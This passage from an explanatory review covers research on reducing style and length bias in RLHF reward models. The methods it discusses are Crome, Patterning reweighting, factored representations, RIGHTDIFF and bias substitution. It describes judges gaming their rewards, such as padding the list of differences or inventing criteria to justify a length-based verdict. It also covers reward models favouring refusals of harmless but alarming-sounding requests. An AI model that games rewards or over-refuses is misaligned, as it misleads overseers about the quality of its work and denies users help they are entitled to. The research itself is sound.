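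The tie pairs contributed, since every version of Crome that included any kind of tie pair did better than one without, but it is less clear what they teach. A judge could learn to give equal scores whenever neither response is relevant, and still favour numbered steps whenever both are. Crome also depends on the language model to identify which qualities matter and whether a rewrite is worse, so any mistake the model fails to recognise will be missing from the training data. Replacing Gemini with the open model Gemma 3 27B reduced the gain over RRM to 2.6 points.

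### Reweighting the same labels

If reweighting the existing training pairs improved the judge, that would show the labels already contained what it needed. Wang and colleagues tested this in *Patterning in Practice*. They began with an ordinary reward model built on Gemma 2 9B and estimated how giving more weight to each of its 74,508 training pairs would change its loss on RM-Bench's three splits.

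To do this, they sampled many slightly altered versions of the trained network. If the versions that did better on a given training pair also tended to do better on the Hard split, giving that pair more weight should improve the Hard score. They calculated weights that should lower the loss on Hard and raise it on Easy, and trained a new model with them. About 5 per cent of the weights were negative, and for those pairs they swapped the chosen and rejected responses.

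The Hard score rose by 14.2 points and the Easy score fell by 14.0, while the overall average dropped from 66.9 to 66.4. The table shows the before and after percentages for four of the benchmark's five categories.

| | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 87.6 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 |
| Chat | 90.5 → 65.5 | 73.2 → 74.3 | 29.9 → 65.9 |
| Maths | 88.7 → 77.3 | 60.6 → 58.4 | 21.4 → 35.2 |
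| Code | 73.0 → 73.2 | 52.2 → 52.9 | 29.1 → 29.4 |
| Harmless requests that sound alarming | 96.3 → 52.2 | 92.2 → 75.4 | 74.9 → 89.1 |

The Normal score fell slightly, so the new judge is no better at detecting mistakes. But reducing style bias alone should have raised the average a little. Suppose a right answer outscores a wrong one in the same style by half a standard deviation on average, and the more elaborate answer gets a bonus of 0.65 standard deviations. The judge would then score 87 per cent on Easy, 69 on Normal and 44 on Hard, close to the original figures, with an average of 66.9. Cutting the bonus to 0.2 would change the scores to 76, 69 and 62 and raise the average to 68.9. The actual average fell, which suggests that the reweighting also did some harm.

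Much of that harm is in the last row, where the wrong answer is a refusal, and refusals are usually short. When the right answer was the more elaborate one, the new judge still chose the refusal almost half the time. Wang and colleagues traced this bias toward refusals largely to 2,112 training pairs in which the chosen response was at least twice as long as a rejected refusal. The length correction had cut these pairs' average weight to 0.27 and reversed more than a quarter of them. When the team restored their normal weight, about two-thirds of the damage disappeared and the gain on Hard remained.

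The result for chat is better, because the judge no longer favours either style overall. But its Easy and Hard scores are both more than eight points below its Normal score, and all three should be similar if style had stopped affecting its judgments. The judge may still favour elaborate answers on some pairs and plain ones on others, though the content missing from the short versions may also contribute to the gap.

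A more detailed target, with separate goals for each category, avoided most of the problem with refusals. It raised RM-Bench accuracy by 10.2 points on Hard, 0.6 on Normal and 1.7 overall. However, accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simpler target. This drop matters because RM-Bench supplied both the target and the test. Even RewardBench 2 was not fully independent, since the team consulted it when choosing their settings. Patterning has therefore made judges less swayed by style, with some offsetting biases, but there is hardly any evidence that it has made them better at detecting quality.

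Another approach keeps the labels and changes the judge's internal structure. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, split a reward model's representation of a response into two parts and let only one affect the score. Training pushes anything that helps predict the label out of the other part. They report that their judges became less sensitive to length and sycophancy. But if annotators reliably overrate responses with a confident tone, tone helps predict the label, and this objective does not distinguish it from quality.

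### Rewarding reasons as well as verdicts

Developers can supervise a generative judge's reasons as well as its verdict. If this worked, it would show that a correct verdict alone is too weak a signal. For example, a judge might pick the $100 answer because it is short, then invent a criterion about conciseness to justify the choice.

*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to work in four steps. The judge lists the differences between two responses and marks which ones matter, turns those into criteria, compares the responses on each criterion, and gives a verdict. A much larger language model writes the training examples without seeing the labels. When it writes the criteria, it sees only the request and the list of differences, so it can't tailor them to a response it already prefers. The team discards any example whose verdict contradicts the label or whose quotations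 don't appear in the responses. The differences and criteria in the remaining examples become the reference evidence.

During reinforcement learning, the reward is the product of two numbers:

reward = (1 if the verdict matches the label, otherwise 0) × (total match with the reference evidence / number of reference items)

Another language model scores how well each of the judge's claims matches a reference item, from 0 to 1. If there are four reference items, and the judge matches one perfectly and another at 0.6, a right verdict earns 1.6 / 4, or 0.4. A wrong verdict earns nothing, however well its claims match. Each claim can match only one item, and claims beyond the number of reference items don't count. Without that limit, the judge learned to list an average of 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3.

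The table shows results for a judge built on Qwen3-8B. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts whose reasons did not match the reference evidence.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Right verdict, unmatched reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5% |
| Then reward for the verdict alone | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6% |
| Then reward for verdict and reasons | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1% |

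Rewarding only the verdict made the judge slightly better on the older benchmark but worse on RM-Bench, which penalises style bias. It also nearly doubled the share of correct verdicts whose reasons did not match the evidence. The full method had the lowest share, as expected, because it trains the judge to match that evidence. Its 4.3-point gain over the verdict-only judge on RM-Bench more strongly suggests that the reasons affected the verdicts.

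Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report similar results with a related method in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*. They reward the judge for agreeing with a separate small model that sees one criterion at a time and doesn't see the judge's final verdict. On HelpSteer3 data, rewarding verdicts alone raised verdict accuracy from 72.8 to 74.9 per cent but lowered accuracy on individual criteria from 58.6 to 54.3. With their method, the two figures were 76.7 and 65.8. The two projects share several researchers and most of their training data, so they don't fully confirm each other. Their results also differ, because in the second project rewarding verdicts alone raised a smaller judge's RM-Bench score by about a point. Such training therefore doesn't always make judges more vulnerable to style.

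Neither method produces the most accurate judges. *RIGHTDIFF* does not compare its method with Skywork-Reward-V2, whose Qwen3-8B version scores 82.6 on RM-Bench, against 76.1 for RightDiff. However, Skywork-Reward-V2 used 26 million examples, while RightDiff used only about 55,000.

Matching reasons are also limited as evidence that a judge tracks quality. The larger model's reasons are used only when its verdict agrees with the label, which helpfully removes pairs where annotators picked the wrong response and the model chose the other. But if both preferred the $96 answer, the reference evidence will support $96, and the judge will be rewarded for repeating it. A judge could also write suitable reasons and still decide by length. Detecting this would require editing content and length separately.

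### When removing one bias strengthens another

A correction can work as intended on the judge and still make the model trained with it worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues used the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 to train a small Llama chatbot by reinforcement learning. In some runs, they subtracted a penalty from each response's score for every token it contained.

With the largest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions did not change. Without the penalty, training changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

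Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. Expressing doubt takes words, so a penalty on length discourages it. Reward models also tend to favour confident responses already. Accuracy may also have fallen because shorter responses leave the model less room to work out an answer. A developer who measured only length would have counted the correction as a success.

A simplified case shows how this can happen even if the judge's taste for confidence stays the same. Suppose a judge's score adds up length, L, and confidence, C, with weights w(L) and w(C), and both features vary normally in the starting model's responses. Training with the usual penalty for moving away from that model, of strength β, then shifts average confidence by

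shift in C = [w(C) × Var(C) + w(L) × Cov(C, L)] / β

Let the weights, the variances and β all be 1. If longer responses tend to be less confident, with a covariance of −0.5, training raises confidence by 0.5. Removing the reward for length sets w(L) to zero, and training then raises confidence by 1. If length and confidence are uncorrelated in the starting model, confidence rises by 1 whether or not length is rewarded.

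The result therefore depends on the model being trained, which a benchmark of fixed responses does not measure. Lamparth and colleagues prove this more generally. They construct four cases that differ only in the starting model. The judge, the correction and the test data are the same, so the test scores are identical. In the first case, the correction succeeds. In the second, it improves the trained model but strengthens a different bias. In the third, it only moves the bias elsewhere, and in the fourth, it removes something useful. The test data could not distinguish these cases even if the true quality of every response were known.

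They also retested a published correction for length on five reward models. Across all responses to a set of chat prompts, the correction cut the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. But a judge has to choose among responses to the same prompt, and in those comparisons four of the five corrected models favoured shorter responses. For three of the four, this preference was stronger than their original preference for longer or shorter responses. In one case, using the corrected judge to pick answers to school maths problems lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

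Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. They recommend using a corrected judge for best-of-N sampling or a short training run, with at least two starting models, and then measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness in the outputs. This test can rule out substitution only among the features a developer thinks to measure.

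Methods for improving the judge itself also require correct answers. Skywork-Reward-V2 relied on annotators who could look up a fact or run a program. Crome needs a language model that can detect when a rewrite has made an answer worse, and RightDiff needs one that gives sound reasons. Patterning took its target from RM-Bench, where tests and people had already established which answers were right.

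Independent checks like these are scarce for work such as research plans, and correcting a judge on checkable answers may not make it better at judging such work. In Patterning, the same set of weights raised the Hard score by 36 points in chat but by only 0.3 in code.
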